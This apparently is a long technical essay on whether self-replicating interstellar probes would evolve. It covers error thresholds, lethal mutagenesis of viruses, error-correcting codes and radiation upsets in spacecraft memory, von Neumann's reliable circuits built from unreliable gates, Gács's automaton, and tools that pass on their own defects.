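In the simple model, mutants displace the master because they are numerous and all of them replicate. Mutants that cannot replicate do not compete. Wilke cites a proof by Günter Wagner and Peter Krall that an error threshold exists only if no mutations are lethal. The result applies to an infinite population of constant total size, where a few intact individuals always remain however high the error rate.

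There is some disagreement about this. *Quasilocalization under coupled mutation-selection dynamics* (2026) cites a 2007 paper with the opposite claim in its title, *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*. The model that Bull and colleagues use also has both lethal mutations and a threshold. Its mutants suffer fewer harmful mutations than the master, which allows them to overtake it.

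By the same reasoning, the threshold for probes rises tenfold if nine in ten faults are lethal to originals and mutants alike and the rest halve the replication rate. Lethal faults reduce both types equally, so only the remaining tenth help the mutants catch up. The new threshold is 7 × 10^-12 errors per bit, or about 7 wrong bits per copy. But at that rate only one copy in 1,000 would be intact, so each probe would have to build an average of 1,000 daughters to replace itself.

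The fleet would die out long before then. A fleet goes extinct when even its best type leaves fewer than one working successor on average. If each original builds two daughters, this happens above 0.69 wrong bits per copy, which is again about 7 × 10^-13 per bit because both calculations use the logarithm of 2. With ten daughters per probe, the limit would be about 2.3 × 10^-12 per bit. So if most faults are lethal, a fleet with too many errors would go extinct rather than be taken over by altered designs.

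### Driving viruses to extinction

Virologists have tested the effects of very high error rates by giving viruses *mutagens*, drugs that increase mutation. Some resemble the building blocks of RNA, so the virus incorporates them while copying its genome and then miscopies them in the next round. RNA viruses are good subjects because they already make many errors. Comas and colleagues list about 0.8 mutations per genome per copy for poliovirus and 0.2 for HIV.

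*Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* lists experiments in which mutagens reduced the fitness of poliovirus, foot-and-mouth disease virus, hepatitis C virus, HIV and others. *Stochastic Simulations Suggest that HIV-1 Survives Close to Its Error Threshold* cites a laboratory experiment in which doubling or tripling the mutation rate wiped out an HIV infection. By contrast, a probe fleet with 10^-17 errors per bit would reach the threshold only if its error rate rose about 70,000-fold.

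The experiments show that too many mutations can destroy a population, but researchers disagree about whether the viruses crossed Eigen's threshold. *Potential Benefits of Sequential Inhibitor-Mutagen Treatments of RNA Virus Infections* treats extinction as the expected result of crossing it. Wilke calls that description "at best a misnomer", because Eigen's threshold concerns which type prevails in a population that survives. *Lethal mutagenesis and evolutionary epidemiology* uses the virus's growth rate and the harm done by mutations to derive a separate limit for extinction. Defective genomes may also kill off a virus before it reaches the error threshold, by using up resources inside a cell that intact genomes need. Probes around different stars would be less exposed to this, because each star has its own supply of material.

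Extinction alone cannot settle the dispute, because each of these explanations predicts it. To demonstrate Eigen's threshold, an experiment would have to show a fitter type losing to one more tolerant of mutations while the population survived. Bull and colleagues wrote in 2005 that nobody had done this. They suggested trying it with RNA in a test tube, where a short functional sequence might displace a longer, slightly better one because it has fewer sites where mutations can occur.

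Bull and colleagues also discuss drugs that instead lower a virus's mutation rate, to stop it from evolving resistance to other treatments. They argue that both approaches could work because viruses persist across a wide range of mutation rates between the two extremes. Mutagens also have the drawback of favouring resistant viruses. For example, poliovirus exposed to the mutagen ribavirin evolved to copy itself more accurately.

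## Error-correcting codes and the preservation of a blueprint

Radiation would add errors to the stored blueprint that the next generation inherits, much as a mutagen does to a virus's genome. In the reference case, a probe has to keep its blueprint for about 1,000 years, half of them in flight. Error-correcting codes can remove nearly all the errors that build up in that time, using little extra memory, provided that the errors strike different bits independently, which they often have not done on real spacecraft.

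### Radiation and spacecraft memory

When a fast ion or proton passes through a memory chip, the charge it releases can flip a bit, an error engineers call an upset. The memory cell can still store a new value, although the accumulated radiation dose may eventually ruin the chip.

Owens and Leveson report in *A Comparative Look at MBU Hazard Analysis Techniques* that each megabyte of memory on Gravity Probe B, a satellite launched in 2004 to test general relativity, had roughly two upsets a day, or about 2.5 × 10^-7 per bit per day. At that rate, an uncorrected copy of the reference blueprint would gain about three wrong bits a second, and after 1,000 years about 8 per cent of its bits would be wrong. The error threshold is only 0.7 wrong bits in the whole blueprint.

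The upset rate would be different between the stars. Gravity Probe B orbited through the regions near Earth where upsets are most common. An interstellar probe would avoid those regions but lose the Sun's protection against cosmic rays from elsewhere in the galaxy. *Galactic Cosmic Rays at Mars and Venus* (2022), which draws on 17 years of data from the Mars Express spacecraft, shows that these cosmic rays weaken when the Sun is active and strengthen when it is quiet.

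Shielding reduces the radiation dose. *Measurements of Forbush decreases at Mars* (2017) reports that radiation at the Martian surface falls as air pressure rises, because there is more air overhead to absorb it. However, cosmic rays create secondary particles when they hit the atmosphere, and would do the same in a probe's shield.

The type of memory matters too. Ellery and Eiben would give their lunar machine magnetic core memory, which stores each bit as the direction of magnetisation of a small ferrite ring. It keeps data without power, and the Apollo guidance computer used it. But even at a milligram per ring, 10^12 rings would weigh 1,000 tonnes. Flash memory is far more compact, but Hansen, Hillman and colleagues warn in *Architectural Consequences of Radiation Performance in a Flash NAND Device* that even new flash chips can corrupt data without any external stress, and that radiation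 affects flash in so many ways that many typical correction schemes may not work.

### Repairing one wrong bit

The simplest protection is to store several copies and take a majority vote on each bit. With three copies, the vote fails only if at least two are wrong. If each copy is independently wrong with probability *p*, the vote fails with probability about 3*p*^2. Ellery and Eiben point to a natural example, the bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans*, which survives extreme radiation by keeping an average of four to ten copies of its genome.

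A Hamming code can repair a single wrong bit with less extra memory. The (7,4) version stores four data bits in a seven-bit word. The data go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and check bits go in positions 1, 2 and 4. Each check bit takes whichever value gives its group an even number of 1s:

- group 1 consists of positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- group 2 consists of positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- group 4 consists of positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

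The data 1011 become the word 0110011. If radiation flips position 6, the word becomes 0110001. Group 1 still has an even number of 1s, but groups 2 and 4 now have odd numbers. Adding 2 and 4 gives 6, the position of the wrong bit, and the decoder flips it back. The method works because each position belongs to a different combination of groups.

The code cannot correct two wrong bits in the same word. If positions 6 and 7 both flip, the word becomes 0110000 and only group 1 fails. The decoder then changes position 1, which was correct. The result, 1110000, passes every check but gives the wrong data, 1000. An eighth bit, which makes the total number of 1s even, lets the decoder detect a double error but not correct it.

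Spacecraft use longer Hamming codes. Gravity Probe B had 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data. On the X-ray Timing Explorer, an orbiting observatory, a Hamming code corrected every single-bit upset in the science recorder. According to Owens and Leveson, errors remained in words with several wrong bits, but at worst these amounted to 2 × 10^-9 errors per bit per day, far less than the mission could tolerate. At that rate, the reference blueprint would still gain 2,000 wrong bits a day.

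### Bursts of errors

On Cassini, the mission to Saturn, engineers predicted the rate of single upsets fairly well, but the rate of multiple upsets was orders of magnitude higher than they had expected. The same happened on Gravity Probe B. On both spacecraft, the bits of each word sat next to one another on the chip, so one particle could flip several of them. Gravity Probe B had about 38 such events. The operations team had time to deal with 33 of them before the computer used the affected memory, but the spacecraft's computers still rebooted five times, twice because they had executed a corrupted word.

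One remedy is to spread the bits of each word across the chip. A particle that flips four neighbouring bits then causes one error in each of four words, and the Hamming code repairs them all.

Reed–Solomon codes can handle bursts directly. They work on symbols, which are groups of bits, and the principle resembles fitting a line to points. Two numbers define a straight line. If a machine stores four points on the line and one later changes, the other three still lie on the original line, and no other line passes through three of the four. The machine can therefore recover both numbers. Reed–Solomon codes do this with curves of higher degree and exact whole-number arithmetic. Adding 2*e* check symbols lets the code correct any *e* wrong symbols.

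A standard version for spacecraft adds 32 check symbols to 223 data symbols of 8 bits each, which takes only 14 per cent more memory. It corrects any 16 wrong symbols, however many bits are wrong in each, so it can repair any single burst of up to 121 bits. The computer on the Gaia space telescope used a stronger version, with 32 check bits for every 64 data bits, which can correct the failure of any two memory devices. In *Correlation of Single-Board Computer Ground-Test Data and On-Orbit Upset Rates*, Hansen, Ecale and colleagues detected no case of two 4-bit symbols being wrong at once.

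### Shannon's theorem and scrubbing

In 1948, the mathematician Claude Shannon calculated how much redundancy reliable communication requires. His result also applies to storage. If each stored bit flips independently with probability *p*, the capacity of the memory, in bits of data per stored bit, is

*C* = 1 + *p* log2 *p* + (1 − *p*) log2(1 − *p*)

The designers can make the chance of an error as small as they like, though not zero, by storing slightly more than 1/*C* bits for each bit of data and encoding the data in large enough blocks. When *p* is 10^-6, the minimum memory needed is only 0.002 per cent more than the original data takes up. When 8 per cent of bits are wrong, as after 1,000 years in Gravity Probe B's memory, the minimum is about 1.7 times the size of the original data. The theorem guarantees that suitable codes exist but does not show how to construct them. According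 to Ellery and Eiben, turbo codes, which date from 1993, come closest to the limit.

The storage needed rises steeply if a probe leaves errors uncorrected. After 10,000 years in the same memory, 42 per cent of bits would be wrong, and the encoded blueprint would have to be more than 50 times the size of the original to be recoverable. Once half the bits are wrong, the stored data are indistinguishable from random noise, so a probe on a very long flight has to correct errors on the way.

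The usual method is *scrubbing*. The computer reads each block of memory, corrects any errors and writes the block back, so that errors have little time to accumulate. Gravity Probe B took as little as 10 seconds to scan a megabyte. At that speed, one pass through the reference blueprint would take about two weeks.

### Redundancy in the reference case

Suppose a probe keeps several copies of its blueprint and scrubs them 10,000 times per generation, or about once every five weeks. At each scrub, it takes a majority vote on every bit and resets all the copies to the result. Suppose also that each bit in each copy has an independent 10^-6 chance of flipping between scrubs.

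With 11 copies, a vote fails only if at least six copies are wrong at the same position. There are 462 ways to choose six copies out of 11, so the chance is about

462 × (10^-6)^6 ≈ 4.6 × 10^-34

Over the fleet's history there are 10^12 bits × 10^4 scrubs × 10^11 copying events, or 10^27 votes. The expected number of wrong bits is therefore about 5 × 10^-7. The table gives results for other numbers of copies and for a fleet that keeps replacing its probes for a billion years.

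| Copies in each probe | Expected wrong bits, 10^11 copying events | Expected wrong bits, 10^17 copying events |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^21 |
| 5 | 10^10 | 10^16 |
| 7 | 35,000 | 3.5 × 10^10 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 130,000 |
| 11 | 5 × 10^-7 | 0.5 |
| 13 | 2 × 10^-12 | 2 × 10^-6 |

Going from 11 copies to 13 reduces the expected number of wrong bits by a factor of about 270,000. Eleven copies take up only 1.4 terabytes, and a more efficient code would need less.

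The result is very sensitive to the upset rate. At Gravity Probe B's rate, a bit would have about a 9 × 10^-6 chance of flipping in five weeks, and the expected number of wrong bits with 11 copies would rise from 5 × 10^-7 to about 0.26. Daily scrubbing would reduce that number to about 4 × 10^-9. A probe with error-prone memory could therefore compensate by scrubbing it more often.

### Ellery and Eiben's proposal

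Ellery and Eiben propose storing five copies of their lunar machine's instructions, modelled on the Space Shuttle's five computers, and protecting them with several layers of error-correcting codes. Each code encodes the output of another, so one layer can repair errors that another missed. Spacecraft already combine a Reed–Solomon code with a convolutional code, which adds redundant bits continuously instead of in blocks. Ellery and Eiben note that designers could keep adding layers to reach any error rate they wanted, but this would take more memory.

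They consider 10^-9 errors per bit routinely achievable in space and 10^-15 desirable for a population of up to a million machines. At that lower rate, the chance that a given bit is wrong in at least one of a million machines is 10^-9. They conclude that codes might only slow evolution, because copying errors would eventually arise if the population exceeded its limit on generations.

An error rate of 10^-15 would be much too high for the reference fleet, because the fleet would still produce about 10^8 wrong bits. If one in a million of those disabled a shut-off, there would be about 100 runaway variants.

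But Ellery and Eiben chose their target for a much smaller population, and codes can do far better. Under the table's assumptions, five copies give about 10^-13 errors per bit per generation, and seven give about 3.5 × 10^-19. Their conclusion holds for a population that grows too large for its error correction. If errors are independent and designers know how large a fleet will become, they can make even one wrong bit very unlikely.

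An interstellar fleet would depend more on error-correcting codes than a lunar one would. Ellery and Eiben's other main safeguard is to control the supply from Earth of scarce materials, such as salt, that the lunar machines need to replicate. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, concedes that of the two, only error correction would work for an interstellar probe.

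### Keeping data for a billion years

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions run by artificial intelligence could pursue fixed goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Part of their case is that error correction would correct scattered faults in stored data, while copies in many places would protect against accidents that destroyed a whole computer. As long as the institution replaced each lost copy, only a catastrophe that struck every site at about the same time could erase the data. They think separate space colonies could stay true to the same original in this way.

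One reader objected that with any fixed amount of redundancy, an error becomes likely over a long enough period, and asked how much memory it would take to keep a petabyte intact for a billion years with less than a 1 per cent chance of error. The reply, which Forethought links to, assumes that a computer takes a majority vote on each bit once a day. Three copies would still leave about a million errors, but five would give a 99.99 per cent chance of no errors. Keeping five copies at each of five sites, to guard against local accidents, would take 25 copies.

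The calculation uses an upset rate of 1.5 × 10^-11 per bit per day. Gravity Probe B's rate was about 17,000 times higher, and at that rate five copies would leave about 460 million errors. Nine copies would reduce the expected number to about 0.0004. The storage argument therefore still holds in a much harsher environment if four more copies are added.

Wear is a harder problem for a probe. Error correction cannot recover data from a disk that has lost its magnetism, so the reply assumes a functioning civilisation that supplies power and replaces old hardware. A probe in flight for 500 years would have to carry spare memory or make it on the way.

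The reader also wondered whether a civilisation that used 24/25 of its storage for redundancy would lose out to its competitors. The answer was that only a few crucial files, such as a probe's blueprint, would need so much protection. Even 25 copies of the blueprint would take up only about 3 terabytes.

The group Formation Research accepts the storage argument but considers such permanence dangerous, because a harmful regime run by machines might never change. It suggests, among other measures, deliberately introducing errors into the machines. If such errors reached the blueprint of a self-replicating probe, they would supply the variation that the probe's designers were trying to prevent.

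Forethought's argument is limited because a machine that learns may still change its goals, even when error correction keeps its stored data and programs intact.

### Failures that extra copies may not prevent

The calculations above assume that errors are independent. If one probe in a billion suffered damage that changed the same bit in at least six of its 11 copies, the reference fleet would produce about 100 heritable faults, no matter how small the number in the table is. A power surge during scrubbing or a flaw shared by a batch of chips might cause such damage. Using different kinds of memory in different parts of the probe would reduce the risk.

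Copies of the blueprint at other stars would be better protected from a local accident. A damaged probe could request a new copy from a neighbour 5 light years away, and the first data would arrive after ten years. The transmission would take 12 days at a million bits a second, or 32 years at a thousand. The probe would first have to detect the damage, which is easy if its memory no longer works but hard if one bit has changed in most of its own copies of the blueprint.

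Correction itself can also go wrong. *In-flight observations of multiple-bit upset in DRAMs* (Swift and Guertin, 2000) traces Cassini's many uncorrectable errors partly to a design flaw in its correction circuitry. On the Van Allen Probes, upsets that the data recorder could correct still led to corrupted data. *Software controlled memory scrubbing for the Van Allen Probes Solid State Recorder* attributes this to a subtle hardware defect, which engineers reproduced on the ground and worked around with new software sent to the spacecraft. NASA's *MRO Spaceflight Computer Side Swap Anomalies* warns of a defect in another spacecraft computer that could let uncorrectable memory errors accumulate.

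Distant copies could restore a blueprint that such a defect had damaged, but they could not remove the defect from the hardware. If every probe had the same correction circuits, those circuits might all make the same mistake, and no engineers would be nearby to find it. Even well-designed circuits can fail at random, so they need protection as well.

Error correction cannot fix a mistake in the original blueprint, because every copy would contain it and a vote among the copies would preserve it. The designers would have to find the mistake before launch or send a correction afterwards.

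If a vote among a probe's copies of a bit gives the wrong value, the probe resets all the copies to that value and passes it on to its daughters. Their codes then protect the error from further change almost as well as they would protect the correct bit. Distant copies can help, because lineages that branched off before the error still have the correct bit. Probes could check for differences by exchanging a hash, a short value computed from the blueprint, and send the whole file only if the hashes differed.

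If a probe loses all its good copies of the blueprint, only an outside source can replace them. Suppose each of five probes has a 1 per cent chance of losing its blueprint during the ten years it takes to request a replacement and begin receiving it. If the losses are independent, the chance that all five lose it in the same ten years is 10^-10. But if all five inherited a fault from the same parent, none has a good copy, and a vote among them would preserve the fault. Because a probe's nearest neighbours may all have the same parent as it does, it would need to compare its blueprint with those of distant relatives or with the original at home.

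## Reliable computation with unreliable parts

The calculation for 11 copies of a blueprint covers only damage to the stored bits. It assumes that the circuit that reads the copies and takes the vote works perfectly, but radiation can also cause errors in a processor's gates, the small components that each combine a few input bits into one output bit.

Suppose each probe has one voting circuit, with about a 3 × 10^-18 chance of failing on each vote, the same as the chance that a bit in Gravity Probe B's memory flipped in a given microsecond. The reference fleet takes 10^27 votes, so about 3 billion would go wrong, and each would write the wrong value into all 11 copies. By comparison, the expected number of wrong bits from damage to the copies alone was 5 × 10^-7. A second circuit could check the first, but it would need checking too, as would every circuit added after it.

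### Von Neumann's bundles

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956, von Neumann (1952) showed that a machine does not need a perfect checker. He assumed that every gate gives the wrong output with the same probability *ε*, independently of the others. Errors then build up along a chain of gates. If each step has a 0.5 per cent chance of flipping a bit, the bit is right only 68 per cent of the time after 100 steps and barely more than half the time after 1,000. The machine therefore has to correct errors throughout the computation.

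His method changes an ordinary circuit in three ways:

1. A bundle of *N* wires, all meant to carry the same bit, replaces each wire. In his main example, the bundle counts as a 1 if at least 93 per cent of its wires carry a 1, and as a 0 if at most 7 per cent do. Anything in between is a malfunction.
2. *N* gates working in parallel replace each gate. Each takes one wire from every input bundle and supplies one wire of the output bundle.
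3. After each such stage, the machine splits every wire into three, shuffles the wires and feeds them in threes to *N* majority gates, which output whichever value at least two of their inputs carry.

The last step is necessary because errors in the inputs can add up in the output. If two input bundles each have 5 per cent of their wires wrong, the output bundle may have about 10 per cent wrong. Without the shuffle, the three wires from one split could go to the same majority gate, where an error in the original wire would make all three inputs wrong.

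If a fraction *η* of the wires are wrong and the errors are independent, a perfect majority gate gives the wrong output with probability 3*η*^2 − 2*η*^3. Since the majority gates also fail, the fraction wrong after restoration is

*η*' = *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*^2 − 2*η*^3)

If 10 per cent of wires are wrong and gates fail 1 per cent of the time, this gives 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.028, or about 3.7 per cent. The table shows the same bundle after repeated restoration for three gate failure rates.

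| Gate failure rate | Wrong at start | After one restoration | After two | After three | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 3.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 12.2% | 13.3% | 13.9% | 14.6% |
| 20% | 10% | 21.7% | 27.2% | 30.9% | 50% |

At a failure rate of 10 per cent, slightly more of the bundle's wires carry the wrong value, but a clear majority stay right, so the bundle still carries the bit. At 20 per cent, the bundle eventually loses the bit.

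Majority voting can preserve a signal only if each gate's probability of failure, *ε*, is less than 1/6. When slightly fewer than half the wires are wrong, a vote among three wires multiplies the margin below one half by 3/2, and gate failures multiply it by 1 − 2*ε*. The margin grows only if 3/2 × (1 − 2*ε*) is greater than 1, which requires *ε* to be less than 1/6.

A complete machine needs better gates than this, because it has to compute as well as restore. Von Neumann's design for NAND gates, which output a 0 only if both inputs are 1, works when fewer than 1.07 per cent of operations fail. If 0.5 per cent of operations fail, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions about 3 per cent of the time, and a bundle of 20,000 wires malfunctions about once in 10^18 operations. By the same formula, one malfunction in 10^27 operations would take about 31,000 wires.

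He estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that failed this often would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He thought this impractical with the technology of his day.

### How much noise gates can tolerate

Von Neumann's calculation left open whether better circuits could tolerate less reliable gates. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Hajek and Weller, 1991) answers this question for formulas, which are circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. It proves that formulas of three-input gates can compute any function reliably if *ε* is below 1/6, but not if *ε* is 1/6 or more.

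Their proof of the upper limit begins with the simpler task of preserving one bit through many layers of gates. They showed that at failure rates of 1/6 or more, no three-input gate does this better than a majority gate, and majority gates eventually lose the bit. If a function has enough inputs, at least one must pass through many layers, so the output ends up almost independent of that input.

The construction that works for failure rates up to 1/6 requires gates that fail at a constant, precisely known rate, because its computing gates need inputs with a predictable amount of error. If designers know only that the gates fail no more often than *ε*, the limit on *ε* is between 0.08415 and 1/6.

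For formulas with two-input gates, Unger (2007) proved in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* that the limit is (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9 per cent. He conjectured that the same limit holds for circuits whose gates can feed several others. For such circuits, William Evans and Leonard Schulman showed in 1999 that reliable computation is impossible at error rates above 1/2 − 1/(2√*k*), where *k* is the largest number of inputs to any gate. *Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation* (2024) gives a proof. With three-input gates this bound is about 21 per cent, and it is not known whether such circuits can compute reliably at error rates between 1/6 and the bound.

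Signals with more than two values can help. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) uses gates with two inputs and three possible signals, the third of which indicates an error. These gates can compute reliably at failure rates up to 1/6, although the noise takes a different form when there are three signals.

A probe's designers could easily meet any of these limits. A gate that failed once in a million operations would be more than 80,000 times as reliable as Unger's limit requires, and working electronics fail far less often than that. The limits would matter only if radiation or age had almost ruined the hardware.

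### The cost in extra gates

A reliable circuit made of unreliable gates also needs more gates than a circuit made of perfect ones, and for some functions the ratio has to grow with the size of the circuit. One such function is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any one input bit changes the answer, so the circuit has to read every input correctly. A Hamming decoder calculates parity for each of its groups of bits.

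Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks with Noisy Gates*, proved that a reliable circuit for the parity of *n* bits needs at least on the order of *n* log *n* gates, while a circuit of perfect gates needs only about *n*. Their argument treats the wires as unreliable. If *m* wires carry one input bit and each independently flips it with probability *δ*, they are all wrong with probability *δ*^*m*. The circuit has to keep *n* × *δ*^*m* small, so *m* must grow in proportion to log *n*.

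Roland Dobrushin and S. I. Ortyukov had claimed a more general result in 1977, but Pippenger and his colleagues found errors in the proof. Gács and Gál (1994) gave a correct proof in *Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates*. They showed that a function needs at least on the order of *s* log *s* gates if some input has *s* bits that would each change the answer if flipped.

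*Lower Bounds for Noisy Boolean Decision Trees* points out that this includes the simple question of whether all *n* inputs are 1. A circuit that compares two blueprints in one go has to compute the answer to that question, because the blueprints are identical only if all 10^12 pairs of bits match.

The number of extra parts stays manageable because logarithms grow slowly, and going from a million inputs to a trillion only doubles the logarithm. Dobrushin and Ortyukov also proved that logarithmic redundancy is enough for any function, and Pippenger showed that a broad class of functions needs only a constant factor. Correction also takes time. According to Hajek and Weller, a circuit whose gates fail once in 1,000 operations can work reliably if about 31 per cent of its stages only correct errors. The best lower bound they knew of was 0.2 per cent, so designs with far fewer correction stages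 may be possible.

### Gács's automaton

Bundles protect a computation that ends, but a lineage of probes also has to preserve information through a very long series of operations without outside help. Gács (1986) observed that information stored anywhere in an unreliable computer decays unless the machine actively maintains it.

The computer scientist Peter Gács studied this problem in cellular automata, where each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its neighbours. Noise can put any cell into any state at any step. In a two-dimensional grid, a known rule can preserve one bit indefinitely. A line of cells is harder to protect, and researchers had conjectured that even slight noise would erase all the information stored in it.

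Gács disproved this in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*. Every cell in his automaton is subject to noise, including the cells that make repairs. The automaton groups its cells into blocks, and each block acts as one cell of a second automaton that makes fewer errors. The second automaton can group its own cells into larger blocks in the same way, and so on, so that larger blocks repair larger areas of damage.

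Preserving the bit indefinitely depends on several assumptions, one of which is that the line of cells is infinite. In a finite line, noise will eventually overwrite every cell in the same step. With 1,000 cells that each fail once in a million steps, the chance of this is at most 10^-6000 per step, though failures of fewer cells could destroy the bit much sooner. A probe fleet needs to last for only a finite time, so a finite machine could be enough.

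The errors in different cells must also be independent, or nearly so, and rare enough. If noise chose every cell's next state at random, nothing would carry over from one step to the next. *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (2024) therefore cannot be literally correct when it describes the automaton as stable against any amount of noise.

Correction also has to erase information. When the automaton repairs a cell, the damaged state and the intact state must both lead to the intact state, which leaves no record of whether the cell was damaged. A reversible automaton cannot do this because each of its states has exactly one predecessor. *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* (2021) shows that noise quickly destroys the information such an automaton stores. Erasing information takes energy, so a probe would need power for error correction throughout a 500-year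 flight.

### Voting circuits in a probe

Von Neumann noted that a machine with a single output wire can be no more reliable than the gate that drives it. *The Power of Heterogeneity in Near-Threshold* concludes from this that gates near the output must be highly reliable, while those further back can be less reliable if the circuit has enough redundancy.

A probe can maintain its blueprint without a last gate. Suppose each of the 11 copies has its own voting circuit, which reads all the copies but rewrites only that one. A failed circuit then damages a single copy, which the next scrub repairs. Even if each circuit failed once in a million votes, the expected number of wrong bits in the reference fleet would rise only from 5 × 10^-7 to about 3 × 10^-5. To build a daughter, the parent could write each copy through a separate circuit, and the daughter could take the next vote.

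A single action, such as starting a furnace, is harder to protect. Engineers could put three switches in series, so the furnace starts only if all three close. If each switch independently closes by mistake once in a million times, all three will close by mistake once in 10^18 times. However, the furnace will also fail to start when it should about three times as often as it would with one switch.

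Permanent faults are worse than temporary ones. Unger's theorem concerns gates that fail occasionally, and he sets aside gates that don't work at all. Suppose three circuits vote, and each is wrong once in a million times. The majority is wrong about three times in a trillion. If one circuit breaks and always gives the wrong answer, an error in either of the others makes the majority wrong, which happens about twice in a million times. If each circuit had a 1 per cent chance of breaking every year, fewer than one in 100 would still work after 500 years, so the probe would need to find and replace broken circuits.

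Von Neumann called his assumption of a constant, independent failure rate unrealistic. A gate's failure rate may depend on its inputs, its age and its surroundings. In *The Stability of Biological Systems*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalls that von Neumann used to ask how he could drink three glasses of whiskey, enough to alter the thresholds of his neurons, and still think and walk. He treated this as a separate question from how to build reliable machines out of unreliable parts, because whiskey affects all the neurons at once.

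If all the voting circuits in a probe share a design error, or a voltage drop disturbs them together, they can all give the same wrong answer. Adding circuits reduces the chance that a majority fail independently, but if shared faults produce the same wrong answer with probability *c*, the vote still fails with probability at least *c*.

### What spacecraft have achieved

Spacecraft designers have tried to limit shared faults by using different designs. The Space Shuttle carried five identical computers, according to a 1976 paper by Sklaroff summarised in a blog post, *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026). Four ran in step and compared results, while the fifth ran separately written software as a backup. The post also cites a 2005 study by Sterpone and Violante of triple voting on programmable chips, whose wiring depends on data held in memory. Radiation could change those data,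 and up to 13 per cent of these changes could escape the vote.

This second-hand evidence fits the record of spacecraft memory. On Cassini and the Van Allen Probes too, faults that affected several bits or the correction system itself caused more of the serious trouble than isolated errors did.

### Does the regress end?

One argument that error correction can stop the probes from evolving is that it doesn't require any perfect parts. Von Neumann's restoring gates fail as often as the computing gates, and his calculation includes their failures. When a restoring gate fails, it makes one more wire wrong, and the next stage will probably correct it. The restoring gates therefore need no separate checking, and designers can make the remaining risk as small as they like by using larger bundles of wires.

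The opposing answer is that the mathematics ends the regress only on the assumption that gates fail independently, which adding more gates cannot guarantee. A probe builds its daughters' voting circuits, so a manufacturing fault could weaken all of those circuits together. Ellery and Eiben doubt that error correction can do more than slow evolution, and their doubt is easier to defend by pointing to correlated failures than to random bit errors.

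The first answer is right about passing, independent errors, which a probe could make negligible with modest overhead. Shared faults need other remedies, such as circuits of different designs and comparison with distant probes, and no theorem establishes how well these would work. Shared faults would have to alter blueprints at a rate below 10^-11 per copying event to keep the expected number of altered blueprints in the reference fleet below one. Testing alone could not establish such a rate in advance, because showing it with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 × 10^11 trials without a failure, three times as many as the fleet's copying events.

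## Faults inherited without any change to the blueprint

No machine tool is perfect, so a probe's parts will never match the blueprint exactly. The usual argument is that these flaws don't matter for evolution, because a badly made part is lost with its probe and the daughters are built from the blueprint. In a Centauri Dreams discussion of the engineer John Mathews's plan for self-replicating explorer robots, one reader wrote that manufacturing variation "will not be transmitted to the next generation". On this view, keeping the digital information intact is enough to prevent evolution.

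The claim holds for a chipped telescope mirror but can fail for a tool that helps make its own replacement. Another reader objected that manufacturers leave much of what they know unwritten, and workers learn it on the job. The equivalent in a probe would be anything the tools supply that the blueprint leaves out. It could change from one generation to the next, and no error-correcting code would protect it.

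### Tools that reproduce their own defects

Freitas and Merkle quote two examples of such faults. Chris Phoenix, a writer on nanotechnology, describes a robot arm with a construction error that makes the arms it builds more likely to have the same error. Yudkowsky imagines a defective lever arm that still works but passes the defect to every lever arm it helps make. He compares the defect to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins of its kind misfold while the DNA stays the same.

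What happens to such errors over many generations depends on how much of a tool's error reaches the tool it makes. In the simplest case,

daughter's error = *a* + *b* × parent's error

where *a* is the fresh error that each generation adds and *b* is the share of the parent's error that carries over. The common claim amounts to saying that *b* is zero. Suppose *a* is 1 micrometre, always in the same direction, and the first tool is perfect. If *b* is 0.5, the error rises to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 micrometres and levels off at 2. If *b* is 1, it grows by a micrometre every generation. If *b* is 1.1, it reaches about 0.7 millimetres after 45 generations and keeps accelerating. So tools can pass on part of their errors indefinitely without getting steadily worse, provided that *b* is less than 1 and the final error is small enough for the tools to work.

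### Orgel's theory of ribosomes

The chemist Leslie Orgel raised the problem of accumulating errors in living cells in *The maintenance of the accuracy of protein synthesis* (1963). Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that build proteins, following instructions copied from the DNA. They also contain proteins, so ribosomes make parts for new ribosomes. An imprecise ribosome might therefore lead to even less precise ones, and so on until the cell could no longer make working proteins. Biologists call this an error catastrophe. Unlike Eigen's threshold, which concerns errors in copying the genome, it can happen while the DNA remains intact.

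Orgel published a correction to his paper in 1970. In later models, which Kowald summarises, ribosomes deteriorate until protein production collapses if accuracy is below a critical threshold. Cells normally operate above this threshold, where the models predict that the ribosomes' error rate settles at a stable level.

Cells have kept dividing for billions of years without very accurate ribosomes, the machines that build their proteins. *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis* gives the average error rate of ribosomes as 10^-4, which is 10,000 times the rate of 10^-8 for copying DNA.

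It is less clear whether errors build up within an ageing body. *Translation fidelity coevolves with longevity* lists experiments from the 1980s that found no increase in errors, for example in human cells grown through many divisions and in ribosomes from the livers of ageing mice, though it says these studies have a major caveat. The review *Proteostasis and ageing dissidence* reports that protein production becomes more error-prone with age. According to *Error-prone translation as a driver of proteostasis collapse and neurodegeneration*, a single mutation that makes ribosomes less accurate reproduces many features of ageing. But that mutation is a change in the DNA, and ageing in one body is very different from the collapse of a lineage.

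### Kowald's model

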